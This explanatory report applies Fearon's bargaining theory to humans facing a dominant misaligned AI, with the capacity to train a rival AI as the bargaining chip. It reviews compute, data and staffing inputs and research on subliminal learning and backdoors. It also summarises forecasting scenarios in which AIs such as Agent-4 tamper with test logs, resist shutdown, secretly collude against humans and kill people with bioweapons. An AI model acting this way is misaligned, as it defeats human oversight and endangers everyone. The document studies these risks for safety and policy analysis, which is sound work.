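# Humanity's ability to build a rival AI as a threat and as a bargaining offer

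## How the ability to build a rival AI can be both a threat and an offer

The ability to build a rival AI is bargaining power that humans might still have after a misaligned AI becomes stronger than they are. An AI is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers and users intend. It is dominant when it, or a group of systems acting together, could defeat humanity in a conflict but does not yet control everything. People might still have some chips, laboratories and researchers who know how to train a large model. They could use these to build a rival AI, a separate system capable enough to damage or constrain the dominant one. Humans and the dominant AI could then fight or settle.

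The threat can work even if the rival would not be on humanity's side, as long as the dominant AI stands to lose a lot from having a competitor. This matters because people who failed to control the first system, and who are now working in a hurry, may well fail to control the second.

A latent capacity consists of the people, knowledge, equipment and materials needed to build something that nobody has built yet. For AI, this includes chips, which supply training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It also includes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because a saved copy could give a new project a head start. A party's breakout time is how long it needs to get from latent capacity to a finished system.

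In a negotiation, humans could threaten to train a rival if the AI moves against them. A threat works only with an assurance that the punishment will not follow if the target complies, because an AI that expects a rival whatever it does has nothing to gain from complying. Humans could also offer not to train a rival if the AI leaves them a share of what there is. The offer sounds friendlier, but the AI has to believe the same promise. In both cases the ability to build a rival is leverage, something one side can withhold from the other or inflict on it if they reach no agreement.

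The ability to build a rival AI also endangers the people who have it. An AI that expects a rival has a reason to disempower humans, meaning to remove their ability to affect the outcome, whether or not it kills them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an AI would remove the people who could build its rival. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, criticizes earlier writers for neglecting the possibility that an AI would see humans as a threat to its existence. Whether humans gain or lose from this ability depends on what bargains they and the AI can reach, and political scientists have a model for such bargaining.

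### Fearon's bargaining model of war

Wars destroy things that both sides want, so two governments would do better to agree to the likely result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops them from reaching such an agreement.

In the model, sides A and B divide a pot of size 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and A wins with probability p. Fighting costs A the amount cA and B the amount cB, so war is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A will accept any share larger than p − cA, and B will accept any deal that leaves A with less than p + cB. The divisions between those two numbers are the bargaining range, which both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, so the range exists as long as fighting costs anything. In Fearon's example, two players split $100, and each has an even chance of winning it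 all in a fight that costs each of them $20. The fight is worth $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

The model applies even if the two sides want very different things. One commenter on the forum post *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* uses it to argue that an AI with goals unlike ours would still compromise, because war usually leaves the sides worse off than trade does. If that is right, misalignment alone is not a reason to expect war.

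Fearon's argument needs three assumptions, none of which he considers strong when the parties are states: there is one true probability of victory, even if the sides disagree about it; neither side is risk-seeking; and the sides can divide the prize finely or make up the difference in money or other goods. The second seems least likely to hold for an AI. A system whose goal required nearly all of the prize would place almost no value on half of it, and might prefer a small chance of getting everything to a guaranteed share. Powell (2006) challenges the importance of the third in *War as a Commitment Problem*, where he argues that a bargaining range exists even when the prize is indivisible, so something else must be preventing a settlement.

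Fearon finds two convincing obstacles to a peaceful settlement. One is private information, combined with a motive to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904–5, Japan's leaders could not persuade Russia that their forces were good. Russia would not have believed a bare announcement, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. A laboratory hidden from a dominant AI raises the same difficulty. The laboratory gives its owners no bargaining power unless the AI believes it exists, and any proof that it exists may also reveal where it is.

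The other obstacle is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. Fearon's example is two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings often keep people honest because someone who is cheated can retaliate, but a dead gunslinger can't, and neither can a side that has been permanently disempowered.

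A commitment problem can also arise because one side is growing stronger. Suppose A will be much stronger next year. A would promise moderation now to avoid a fight while it is weak, but nothing will hold it to that promise next year. B may then prefer a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop an opponent from becoming stronger later, like Israel's on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Roughly, a strike makes sense for B when its expected loss of strength is large compared with what it would lose by fighting now. On Fearon's account, B fears the peace it will have to accept once A has grown, even if A never attacks. In Powell's view, large, rapid shifts of power underlie all the main kinds of commitment problem.

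A dominant AI and the humans facing it would both have reason to worry about losing bargaining power. Humans can expect worse terms each year if the AI keeps improving, while the AI can expect suddenly worse terms if humans finish building a rival.

### Goldstein's application to AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies Fearon's model to humans and AIs and argues, on three grounds, that the usual reasons for peace would hold less well between them.

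Goldstein begins with information failures. It is hard to estimate who would win, because a benchmark score does not translate into a chance of victory, no earlier war of this kind exists to learn from, and nobody can read an AI's plans off its trained parameters. He accepts that this difficulty alone would not cause a war, since both sides might be unsure in the same way. But he also expects their estimates to diverge, because AIs and humans may analyse evidence differently, both have reasons to bluff, and people who think of AI as a docile tool will put their own chance of winning at 100% and see nothing to negotiate.

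Humans also cannot count on an AI to honour today's terms, because the balance of power can shift. More data and computing power make models more capable, sometimes in jumps, and AIs may speed this up by improving themselves. Some deals would themselves shift power, such as one to install an off-switch.

The third and last reason is the lack of focal points, which are conspicuous lines where enemies can stop without discussing it. Human armies have used rivers, coastlines, and the difference between soldiers and civilians. These work partly because they apply to both sides, but an AI may have no cities or civilians of its own. Goldstein borrows a remedy from the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1955 proposed publishing "price lists" for military acts. On such a list, each human city might correspond to a particular computing cluster. The lack of focal points affects how far a war would escalate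 more than whether it would start. But it also matters for a promise not to build a rival, because both sides would have to recognise the same point at which permitted research becomes forbidden training.

Goldstein limits this argument to AIs of roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems pose little danger, and much stronger ones have no need to bargain, so a theory of war would no more apply to them than to a person stepping on an ant-hill. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), have a related doubt about negotiated peace. A predator leaves some prey alive because it needs them, but developers design AI systems to do what people already do, so these systems may not need people and are more like an invasive species.

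A dominant AI is near or past the upper end of Goldstein's range. The ability to build a rival is one of the few things that could bring humans back into that range, because the AI would still lose a lot in a war even when humans have almost no chance of winning it themselves.

### The most that humans can obtain

An AI that cares only about its own share will concede no more to humans than it expects to lose by fighting, whatever humans need or deserve. In Fearon's notation, with the AI as side A, this limit is 1 − p + cA, where 1 − p is the share it would lose on average through defeat and cA is its losses from the war itself.

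The most that humans can gain by threatening to build a rival may be very little. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed, and for humans this may be less than they had before AI existed. In his model, once an uncaring AI needs nothing that humans supply, a settlement can leave them better off than before AI only if the share of the AI's potential output they need for that is smaller than the share they can make it lose. The share they can make it lose shrinks as the AI becomes more capable, unless the damage humans can do grows as fast as the AI's potential output. The damage from a rival might grow with that output more than the damage from most weapons would, because a rival competes for the output itself. But the dominant AI's head start may also grow.

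An invented example shows how trust affects the most an AI will concede. The pot is 100, and at first humans can't build a rival. The AI would win a war with probability 0.95 and lose 3 to the fighting whatever the outcome. War is therefore worth 95 − 3 = 92 to the AI, so it will concede up to 8. Humans would win with probability 0.05 and lose 4 to the fighting, so war is worth 5 − 4 = 1 to them and they will accept anything above that. Any settlement that gives humans between 1 and 8 is better than war for both sides.

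An information failure alone could prevent a deal. If humans wrongly put their chance of winning at 15%, they will hold out for 11, but the AI will not concede more than 8. A much stronger AI, with a 99.9% chance of victory and a war cost of 0.1, would concede at most 0.2, leaving almost nothing to bargain over.

The first AI's position changes if humans can build a rival that serves neither side. Humans would build the rival in a war, and in one war out of twenty it would take a pot that the AI would otherwise have won. This lowers the value of war to the AI by 5, to 87, and leaves its value to humans at 1. If the AI is certain that humans won't build the rival in peacetime, it will concede up to 13, which is 5 more than before, even though humans have built nothing.

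The AI is unlikely to be certain that humans will keep the promise. Suppose it does not believe the promise at all and expects a 10% chance of losing everything to a rival during peace. A settlement that gives humans x is now worth 0.9 × (100 − x) to the AI. This exceeds 87 only when x is below about 3.3, which is less than the AI would have conceded if humans could not build a rival.

With partial trust, the result falls in between. If the AI assigns probability q to the promise being kept, the peacetime risk is 0.1 × (1 − q), and it will concede at most 100 − 87 / (1 − 0.1 × (1 − q)).

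| Credence the AI gives the promise | Most it will concede |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13.0 |
| 75% | 10.8 |
| 50% | 8.4 |
| 46% | 8.0 |
| 25% | 5.9 |
| 0% | 3.3 |

So the capacity helps humans only if the AI thinks they are at least about 46% likely to keep their promise. That threshold rises with the danger of a secret project. It would be about 73% if the peacetime risk were 20%, and about 89% if the risk were 50%. If the risk were 5%, the capacity would help humans slightly even if the AI didn't trust them at all. But with no trust and a risk above about 12%, no deal is possible, because the AI would do better to fight even if humans accepted their minimum of 1.

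### What the result depends on

This result depends mainly on the assumption that war would end the capacity, so that the AI is comparing a peace with a 10% risk to a war that removes it. If the same risk remained after an AI victory, because enough chips and trained people had survived, war would be worth 0.9 × 90 − 3 = 78, and the AI would concede up to 13.3 without any trust. If war removed half of the risk, the AI would concede up to 8.3, about the same as before humans had any capacity. Distrust hurts humans to the extent that war would remove the risk, so a capacity located in a few known buildings is far worse for them than one that would survive an attack.

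Slantchev's lecture notes *The Causes of War* (2005) list "costs of peace" as a cause of war, alongside private information, commitment problems and indivisible prizes. The risk that humans will build a rival works like a cost of peace, because the AI faces it for as long as it stays at peace and could end it by going to war.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models the same comparison with shutdown in place of a rival. An AI earns a reward of, say, 1 per time step, and each later step counts for 0.99 of the one before. At each step, there is a 1% chance that humans switch it off. Peace is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. Confrontation always succeeds and secures a future worth 99, but it carries a one-time loss of reward. The AI therefore confronts humans unless that loss exceeds about 49. Saklakov concludes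 that a capable, far-sighted AI will confront humans by default, absent strong alignment or institutional measures.

But Saklakov holds the shutdown risk fixed in this calculation, so humans have nothing to offer. A promise not to shut the AI down, if fully believed, would reduce that risk to zero. Peace would then be worth 100, which is more than confrontation would be worth even if it carried no penalty. The pessimistic default comes largely from leaving out this bargain. Including it helps only if humans can make the promise believable, which is the harder part.

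Making a credible promise not to build a rival is even harder in practice than in the example, which treats humans as one party that can keep its word. A government cannot make promises for a laboratory it does not know about, and the AI has to worry about the least reliable group with enough chips to build a rival. If many groups could build one, the threat is more likely to survive an attack, but the offer is weaker because a promise from any one group is worth less. Humans would do best if they could build a rival quickly in a war but could not build one unnoticed in peacetime. It is not obvious that AI training allows this.

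Humans also have to trust the AI to keep its side of the deal. It concedes up to 13 because they could build a rival, but once they no longer can, it will concede only up to 8. Any deal to hand over the chips would share this problem with Libya's surrender of its weapons programs in 2003. Mohseni recommends that, while humans can still halt the AI's growth, they build devices to bind it to future terms, because they would have to bargain for any later device from a weaker position. Even an early device would have to bind an AI that may eventually outthink the device's enforcers.

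## What it takes to train a rival AI in 2026

In the bargaining model, humans can train a rival without help from the AI they are threatening. In 2026 that is only partly true. People own the chips and power stations, and many have downloaded capable models. But AI systems now write most of the code at at least one leading laboratory, and a dominant AI that helped build its rival might be able to make that rival harmless to it.

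### Chips and electricity

Training a large model means running one enormous calculation on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates the size of that calculation for many models and scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single measure of overall capability. The table below gives some of Epoch's figures. The last two columns were calculated for this report, assuming Nvidia H100 chips that can each do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, run at 40% of that speed for 100 days, and draw 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling.

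| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | 6,100 | 9 MW |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | 19,000 | 27 MW |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | 1,700 | 2.4 MW |

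Epoch labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative and gives none for newer closed models such as GPT-5.5, so outsiders do not know how large the biggest current training runs are.

If the estimates are roughly right, Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 half a year later with about a ninetieth of the compute. Better methods explain some of this, since they lower the compute needed for a given capability every year. Later developers can also train on the outputs of stronger models, which is risky if the stronger model is the one they want to threaten. The figures leave out the experiments and failed attempts before a final run, so a project would need more chips than the table suggests.

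Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest patterns. A new plant takes years to build, so if a conflict destroyed TSMC's plants, humans would have to rely on the chips they already had. That existing stock is large. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put capital spending by the largest data-center companies at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and projected $770 billion for the year.

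Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google holds about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and three quarters of Google's share consists of chips it designed. With so few owners, a government could assemble the hardware for a rival by calling a few companies, but a dominant AI could infiltrate or attack those same companies.

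The owners rent much of this hardware to customers who are not training frontier models. Epoch AI finds that a lot of the world's AI compute is outside the top laboratories, though they may take a much larger share within a few years. For now, humans could train a rival on chips that the developer of the dominant AI has never used.

### Data, methods and staff

Training data is probably the easiest input to keep independent. People have copied much of the public web many times, and researchers share large collections such as the Pile, an 800-gigabyte set of text from 2020. A dominant AI can't have written text that people saved before it existed. Recent data is harder to trust, because models now write part of the web and produce many of the practice problems and grades that laboratories use in the later stages of training.

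Training methods are harder to obtain. Companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the AI Index from Stanford University's HAI institute (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their most resource-intensive models. As a result, the staff of a few companies hold much of the knowledge of how to run frontier training, and a government with plenty of chips would still have to recruit them.

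### Open-weight models as a starting point

A project can skip most of that work by downloading an open-weight model and continuing to train it, at a fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. Nobody can recall the weights once they are released, because copies are on private machines in many countries. To remove this part of humanity's latent capacity, a dominant AI would have to find the copies or take away the chips that run them.

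Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or about 8 points, on the ECI, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months and 7 points. Its *Open-weight models* puts the lag longer, at six to seven months, for cyber capabilities, which may matter more in a fight. On the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer, Stanford HAI found the top closed model 3.3% ahead of the top open one in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024.

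The conversion from points to months is approximate. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. These figures cover only released models, and laboratories use their newest models internally first, so the real gap is longer.

A bigger problem is that the lag reflects today's rate of progress. Suppose an AI that improves itself makes progress ten times faster. A project four months behind it would then lack 40 months of progress at today's rate, and would fall further behind unless its own work sped up as well. Today's followers also benefit because the leading companies sell access to their models, publish some of their research and lose employees to competitors, none of which a dominant AI would have to do.

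There are two reasons to be less pessimistic. A rival could do damage without catching up, though nobody knows how close it would have to come. A self-improving AI may also run short of chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a future in which AI systems build their own successors, at a pace set by how much compute is available or by the discovery of more efficient ways to use it. If humans still controlled most of the chips, they could slow the AI's growth while training a rival, but the four-month figure would be irrelevant if the AI controlled most of them.

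### How much of the work AI already does

In the same post, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has said that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Both figures come from the companies themselves, which sell AI coding tools. Lines of code also exaggerate the change. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

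In September Anthropic added a measure that covers research as well as code. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development and does none of it fully autonomously. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AI leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude's share was below 1% in February. Anthropic compiled the figures from its internal records, including Slack messages.

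Even if AI does a large share of the work, people may still be able to do it themselves. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its staff were still writing nearly all of their own code. That model scores 142 on the ECI, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 159. So people could recently build a model 17 points below GPT-5.5 Pro with little help from AI, and most of those people are still around, even if their skills have begun to fade. One Anthropic employee quoted in the June post had not written any code for about five months.

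At first, they would lose speed. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses, with low confidence, that AI speeds up the company's staff by a factor of about 1.55. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment of an Anthropic risk report, notes that it is hard to get calibrated answers from such surveys. If labor were the only limit, a project that takes a year with AI would take about 19 months without it on Redwood's guess, and four years on the staff's estimate. These breakout times differ by about 29 months, in which a dominant AI could do a lot.

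People would miss AI's help most in the engineering. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up some code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. A rival's builders could get some of this help from open-weight models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that two of these models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue.

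AI has taken over much less of the work of deciding what to try. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits and access to chips. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats when they needed a better design. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the cases and failed in much the same ways.

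That evidence comes from only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Anthropic's own evidence is more favorable to AI. Its researchers took 129 moments at which a person had led a project off course and asked Claude models for a better next step. Mythos Preview beat the person 64% of the time, according to another Claude model that acted as judge. But at 127 moments where the person had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Both tests suggest that people still supply much of the direction, so a project without AI would be slow but well directed. Newer models have since come out, though, and a dominant AI would be far stronger than any of those tested. People might also be out of practice by then, after years of leaving these decisions to machines.

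### How a dominant AI could shape its rival

A dominant AI might hinder a rival project more by continuing to help than by withdrawing, because people would notice a withdrawal. It could leave flaws in the code it writes, or choose experiments that steer people away from whatever would work. Human review offers some protection, but it has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the code. Claude's reviews would offer little protection if Claude were the system people distrusted.

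The least obvious route is through training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model through data unrelated to the trait. For instance, experimenters tell the teacher that it loves cats and have it continue thousands of number sequences. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune the student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it may answer "cat."

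*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) explains the effect by a single direction in the model's internal activations. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations along that direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires nearly the same shift, which makes it favor cats. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it was writing, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Different models represent the same concept along different directions, so on this account the trait should not pass between unrelated models. Consistent with this, directions from OLMo models did not help to predict the numbers written by Qwen models.

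Nief, Fu and colleagues give more reason for calm in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In one setup, the share of a student model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9% to 50%, but only to 13% when they removed the standard instructions that had preceded every training example. The effect vanished when they trained all of the model's parameters. Anyone building a rival could apparently avoid the problem by choosing an unrelated starting model and training all its parameters.

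That advice now looks less safe. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer between models that differed in their initial parameters, training data, size and architecture, and also when all of a model's parameters were trained. Transfer between different models was much weaker when it went through numbers. Among small models that shared everything, 97% of students favored the teacher's animal more than any student in the control group did, and the median increase among those was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

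The gap was less consistent when the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next word. A preference for bears then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This setup is closer to how laboratories train one model on another, and the result means that an AI might influence a rival just by grading the rival's text.

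Most of these experiments tested whether small models passed on a favorite animal, and much of the transfer was faint. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviors activated by a trigger) also passed from teacher to student. It also describes a way to identify an acquired trait from the changes in the student's parameters, without access to the training data, which could help people check a rival. But no model in these experiments was trying to get past a check, and a dominant AI that wanted to influence its rival could choose the data for that purpose.

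The danger for bargaining is that the rival would adopt the dominant AI's goals. Such a rival would not threaten the dominant AI, which would then have no reason to concede anything. The dominant AI might even encourage humans to build it, because humans who believed they had a deterrent would be less likely to build a real one.

### What would remain usable, and who would notice

The table's second column contains measurements and published estimates. The third contains inferences from them, assuming people stop using the dominant AI and check whatever it has touched.

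| Input | Evidence | What would probably remain usable |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Five companies own 71% of AI compute | Nearly all existing chips for a few years, if the owners cooperate; few new ones if the factories stop |
| Electricity | About 2 to 200 MW per run (arithmetic) | Enough for a small run almost anywhere, and for a large one at existing sites |
| Data | Large public collections predate current AI | Most older text; little of what AI has written or graded |
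| Staff | AI speeds up work by about 1.5 times (outside guess) to 4 times (staff poll) | Most of the judgment, at between a quarter and two thirds of the speed |
| Training code | Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | Code from before 2025; newer code only after a slow check |
| Open-weight models | Four months behind closed models on average | Every saved copy, except those trained on the dominant AI's outputs |

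Doing without a dominant AI's help would affect chips and data least, and recent code and working speed most. At a rough guess, a determined government could still train something like GPT-5 from scratch in one to two years. Further training of an open-weight model might take a few months. It is unknown whether a dominant AI would see either model as a threat, and this matters more than exactly how long the training would take.

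The effort's visibility depends on its size and on who is looking. By the arithmetic above, a run like Grok 4's needs 200 megawatts, which is hard to hide from anyone with satellite images or access to electricity records. A run like Kimi K2.5's needs 2.4 megawatts and would fit in an ordinary commercial data center among other customers' work. Anthropic writes that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

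Hiding a training run from an AI that already works inside the laboratory would be much harder than hiding it from other people. The Business Times reported that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A secret project would have to keep such agents off its machines and out of its email and purchasing, and a company that suddenly did so would attract attention.

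Neither large nor small training runs are well suited to bargaining with a dominant AI. The large runs most likely to worry it need sites that it could find and attack. Small runs are easy to start in secret, which makes any promise not to build a rival less credible. As methods improve, small runs will be able to produce more dangerous models.

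## AI Futures Project scenarios in which rival AIs settle with each other

Even if humans trained a rival that the dominant AI had not secretly shaped, the rival might not help them, because the dominant AI could offer it a better deal. Two scenarios from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop, explore this possibility. In both, AIs with different goals avoid a war by dividing the future among themselves.

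The scenarios are stories written by asking at each step what seemed likely to happen next, so they are not evidence of what will happen. They are also not independent, because the author of the later one borrowed its treaty from the earlier one after other endings ran into problems. In both stories, companies and governments build competing AIs to beat each other, and no one builds a rival to use as a threat. But the stories are detailed enough to show what each outcome would require.

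### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which the leading American AI company, OpenBrain, is a few months ahead of a Chinese company, DeepCent. By autumn 2027, OpenBrain's model Agent-4 is doing most of the company's research. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, so it wants to keep doing research and gaining resources, and it treats its developer's rules as an annoyance. Researchers find signs of this, but the committee that oversees the company votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

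DeepCent's model, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned, with goals somewhat different from Agent-5's. It recognizes that Agent-5 is doing what it would do itself. In 2028 the two AIs secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each then persuades its own country that the other is building terrifying weapons, and both militaries give their AI a larger role. By 2029 both countries have swarms of armed drones and new missiles, enough for either AI to do great damage to the other's data centers and factories.

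The AIs then propose that both governments replace their AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in an appendix why neither side would need to trust the other during the changeover. If one side broke the deal when the changeover was 30% complete, it would have to fight the converted 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's. Either side could hide a few data centers, but most of the machines in its own country would soon be committed to finding them.

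Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two misaligned AIs, though the governments believe that this treaty protects people. For a while people have a luxurious basic income and cures for most diseases, because Consensus-1 is waiting until it is sure of winning. In mid-2030 it uses biological weapons to kill almost everyone, because people are in the way of its factories.

In Fearon's model, the AIs found a bargaining range and solved their commitment problem. Humans signed the public treaty but were not a party to the real agreement between the AIs. They also gave up their means of training another rival when they handed over the chips.

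### A closer race in the 2026 scenario

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two main assumptions. Two more American companies, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, are only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down. The scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier. No party is dominant, because no AI could be confident of defeating humanity.

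Agent-4 expects its developers to catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its trained parameters. At DeepCent, the copy meets another misaligned AI, Deep-1. They combine their operations so closely that neither could seize power alone. With Agent-4's help, Deep-1 grows into the much stronger Deep-2. Meanwhile, Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph, and the American government has Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, test each other for misalignment. Only Elara-3 is aligned, but Agent-4 has tampered with its logs, and human scientists find the results ambiguous. The President orders Agent-4's shutdown anyway and makes OpenBrain sell most of its compute to Elaris.

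Agent-4 responds by posting its parameters online and offering its services to dozens of governments, warning them that the United States means to dominate them. Washington counters by offering to split 15% of America's AI compute among countries that let its inspectors look for Agent-4. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Iran, refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4. Within weeks, many of the governments hosting it have put it in charge of drone and missile targeting. It also helps terrorist groups make viruses. Even so, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate their chance of taking over at only 10%, and they expect to fall behind as Elara-3 improves. Like the declining side in Fearon's account, they have to fight or settle soon. After an Iranian drone strike on an Elaris data center and a limited American response, they offer Elara-3 a deal.

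| AI | Goals | What it can do to the others | Share of space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elara-3 | Serves the United States and its allies | Outgrow them, using America's much larger supply of compute | 25%, and a free hand on Earth |
| Agent-4 | Its own, with little interest in Earth | Turn its host countries' weapons on them and release viruses | 25% |
| Deep-2 | Its own, with little interest in Earth | Use much of China's military technology | 50% |

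A public arms control treaty conceals this deal. In the first months, governments shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so nobody can train a large model. Intelligence agencies search for undeclared chips, and heavy surveillance guards against new biological weapons. Over the next year, factories produce chips that can run only Consensus-1, again a jointly designed AI, which enforces both the treaty and the secret division of space. Elara-3 tells the White House about both, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments only about the treaty.

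Most people survive and eventually prosper under a world government led by the United States, but humanity loses three quarters of space for good. Deep-2 and Agent-4 have sold out China's leaders and the other authoritarian regimes that relied on them, and those regimes lose power.

These terms are surprisingly poor for the stronger side. A risk-neutral AI would value a 90% chance of keeping everything as much as a guaranteed 90% of space. Leaving Earth aside, it would accept 25% only if it expected the war itself to be at least as bad for it as losing another 65% of space. The AI Futures Project explains the gap by saying that Elara-3 hates the deaths a war would cause and, like the humans it represents, would rather have a small certain share than risk losing everything. Humans who threatened a dominant AI with a rival could not count on it having either trait. In the invented example earlier,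 an AI that cared only about its own expected share conceded 13% at most.

The scenario's author thinks the deal could also have collapsed into a world war, and chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to work out. Kokotajlo, who advised on the scenario, finds its events a little too fast and too optimistic, but says similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

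### Four things a rival could mean for humans

The best case is an aligned rival that protects people. Its developers would have to align it, and governments would have to recognize that they had succeeded and give it enough compute to compete. Elara-3 meets all of these conditions and still has to make concessions to its opponents.

A misaligned rival might instead divide the world with the first AI, as DeepCent-2 does. This requires that each AI can hurt the other, that their goals allow a division, and that they can enforce it without human help. Such a settlement is terrible for humans, but its possibility does not make a rival much less threatening to the dominant AI. In the earlier example, the dominant AI lost 5 out of 100 on average because the rival might win a war, and the rival would be unlikely to accept much less than that in a settlement. The dominant AI therefore loses about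 as much by settling as by fighting, apart from the damage of the war itself, and humans get none of what it gives up. Humans would have little reason to carry out a threat to build such a rival once the threat had failed, a problem that also troubled nuclear planners.

A misaligned rival could also need human allies and reward them for their help. It would have to depend on people for something, such as chips, electricity or soldiers, and keep rewarding them after it stopped needing them. Only the first condition holds in the scenarios. Agent-4 gives its hosts real help with cyberdefense and policing, though it is also helping the criminals. In *AI 2027*'s other ending, where the committee votes to slow down, DeepCent-2 agrees to let an American AI overthrow the Chinese government in return for an extra few percent of the resources in space.

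The remaining possibility is a war between AIs that kills people neither side is targeting. This requires that the AIs fail to reach a deal and that neither can win quickly. In a 2023 comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, called conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. He thinks an AI at peace would lose almost nothing by sparing humans, even if doing so delayed its expansion by a few days. During a war, however, an AI that develops a few days faster than its opponent may end up with a much larger share of everything, so it might strip the land or wreck the climate to save those days, even if it had no wish to harm anyone.

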